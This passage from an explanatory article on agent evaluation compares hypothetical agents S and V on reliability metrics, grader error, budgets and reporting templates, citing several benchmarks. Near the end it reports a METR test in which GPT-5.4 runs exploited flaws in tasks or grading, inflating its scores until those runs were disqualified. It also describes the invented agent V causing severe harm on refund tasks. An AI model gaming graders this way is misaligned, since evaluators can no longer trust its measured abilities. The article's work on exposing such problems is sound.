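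S's 36-point lead on pass^4 is also much less likely to be due to chance than V's 10-point lead on completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for S's lead is about 24 to 48 points for new tasks of the same kind. For V's lead, the interval is about 0 to 20 points for new tasks and about 6 to 14 points for these 100 tasks.

Real agents can also lead on different measures. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models eight times on each of 160 bookkeeping tasks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria (56.4%), Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest pass@8 (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass^8 (2.6%). Chance could explain some of this split, because Muse Spark 1.1 led Claude Fable 5 on pass@8 by only about two tasks, and a pass^8 of 2.6% is about four tasks.

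Changing the formula doesn't always change the ranking much. *DMAIC-Bench* recalculated its ranking with 11 other ways of combining the same components, including the arithmetic mean and the minimum. The top three agents stayed the same every time, and no agent moved more than two places. If one agent is better than another on every component, no formula that rewards every component will reverse their order. S and V can change places because each is better than the other on at least one component.

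### Choosing an agent for three uses

For drafts that a person checks, V is the better choice. Suppose writing a document from scratch takes an hour and checking a draft takes ten minutes. If partial credit accurately measures the work saved, a document takes the person an average of 29 minutes with S and 17 with V. If the person has to discard failed drafts and start again, the averages are 34 and 28 minutes, so V is still faster. This assumes that the person notices the mistakes and that V can't send or change anything before they approve it.

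S is the better choice for unattended refunds. At 100 refunds a day, V would do severe harm about once a day. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. V fails unpredictably on 30%. S fails only on the same 40 tasks, which the shop can leave to its staff if it can recognise them before the agent starts.

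Five successes on each of the other 60 kinds of request aren't enough evidence for the shop to hand them over. V also passed 17 tasks five times out of five, yet it has a 30% chance of failing each of them next time. Rerunning the chosen tasks and counting only the new runs would expose this kind of luck. More runs are also needed to judge safety. Even if the runs are independent, 500 without severe harm are compatible with a true severe-harm rate of up to 0.6%, or about four cases a week at this shop.

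For research where one success in several tries is enough, V is the better choice if someone can recognise a correct answer cheaply. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each successful solution where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. Measured in steps, and stopping at the first success, the cost is:

| Tries allowed | Steps per solved problem, S | Steps per solved problem, V |
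|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 114 |
| 4 | 147 | 114 |

S takes fewer steps than V with one try, but more with four because all its retries fail. Using both agents works best. If S tries each problem once and V gets up to three tries at the ones S fails, they solve 99% of the problems at about 85 steps each. The evaluator should still isolate V's runs from real systems.

### What to report with the scores

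Official guidance doesn't yet cover all of this. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves agent evaluations out of scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. A short report could use the following template, along with the exact versions of the model, harness and tasks. The entries for S and V are invented:

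| Item | What to state | Entry for S and V |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of a step | what counts as one step | one model response with its tool calls |
| Criterion | the conditions for success, and any weights and thresholds | every required condition; partial credit for failures only |
| Grader error | false-fail and false-pass rates for each agent | no errors in 50 passes and 50 failures per agent, so each rate could be up to about 6% |
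| Runs per task | runs planned, finished, crashed and repeated | 5 planned; 6 of 1,000 runs crashed and were repeated |
| Budget | limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached them | 100 steps; no run reached the limit |
| Combination rule | the main score, chosen before the first run | completion rate, with the other five scores beside it |
| Uncertainty | the interval, and whether it covers these tasks or new ones | V leads by 10 points; 95% interval about 0 to 20 for new tasks |
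| Rule violations | number and severity, separate from success | S: none in 500 runs; V: 5 in 500, all severe |

*The unit of a step.* Suppose V's harness logged every tool call as a step, and V made two calls per response. Its 80 steps would count as 40 under the definition used for S, and its discounted score would rise from 0.31 to 0.47, ahead of S. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents on biological data, avoids this ambiguity by defining a step as one model response plus any resulting tool calls.

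*The criterion.* *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) counts a task as passed if it scores at least 0.80, then ranks models by pass rate and then by mean score. With a threshold of 0.60, V would pass every run, because even its failures score 0.6. The definition of a pass greatly affects real results too. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored existing entries to machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% if an entry had to beat the median and 13.3% if it had to win a gold medal.

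*Grader error.* V's failed runs nearly complete the task, so a grader may be more likely to pass them by mistake than S's. If V solved only 60% of its runs and the grader wrongly passed a quarter of the rest, V's measured completion rate would still be 70%. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of grader changed which of four web agents ranked first. Experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while labels from GPT-4o mini put GPT-4o first.

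A judge's occasional errors also matter more when a run has to meet many criteria. Benchek and colleagues' judge wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that people considered met, or 2.6%. If such errors are independent, a flawless answer to a task with 14 criteria, about the benchmark's average, would pass all of them only 70% of the time. A perfect agent would pass eight runs in a row on about 5% of such tasks. The judge's errors may therefore account for part of the very low pass^8 scores.

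*Runs per task.* One run of each task wouldn't be enough to calculate pass^4 or pass@4. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), for 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. With k = 5, one of their coding agents scored 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5% respectively.

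Readers also need to know what happened to runs that didn't finish. If 50 of V's 150 failures were crashes and the software left them out of the total, V's completion rate would rise from 70% to 78%. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) recommends separate records for correct answers, wrong answers, runs that reached a limit, runs that stopped for another reason and runs that never started.

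The budget can change which agent scores higher. With a limit of 60 steps, V would complete nothing and S would still complete 60%. Benchek and colleagues found a reversal between two real models when they varied the spending limit per task. At $1, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%, because its higher prices left Claude Fable 5 with very few tokens. At $50, Claude Fable 5 led 55.2% to about 52%, but it spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. The harness also affects cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of agent configurations whose costs differed by a factor of 33 on identical tasks.

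*The combination rule.* Since S and V each lead on three scores, anyone who chooses the main score after seeing the results can also choose the winner. Even a small change to the rule can change the winner. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares two harnesses, DeepAgents and Codex, running the same model on programming tasks. DeepAgents led 31.11 to 30.56 on the official score. When only valid completions earned credit, its score fell to 25.56, while Codex's stayed at 30.56.

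*Uncertainty.* Without confidence intervals, V's lead on completion rate looks as firm as S's lead on pass^4. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists several influential agent benchmarks that reported scores without confidence intervals, including SWE-bench, GAIA and OSWorld. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving each software project equal weight. In 39 pairs, the difference was either too uncertain or smaller than Huang's 2-point minimum for a meaningful difference.

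*Rule violations.* Without the row for severe harm, V would lead on three of the five remaining scores and look like the better choice for general use. Violations can also inflate the measured success rate. OpenAI describes a METR test in which GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified the runs that had exploited flaws in the tasks or grading. A report should therefore give the number of disqualified runs and the score with and without them.
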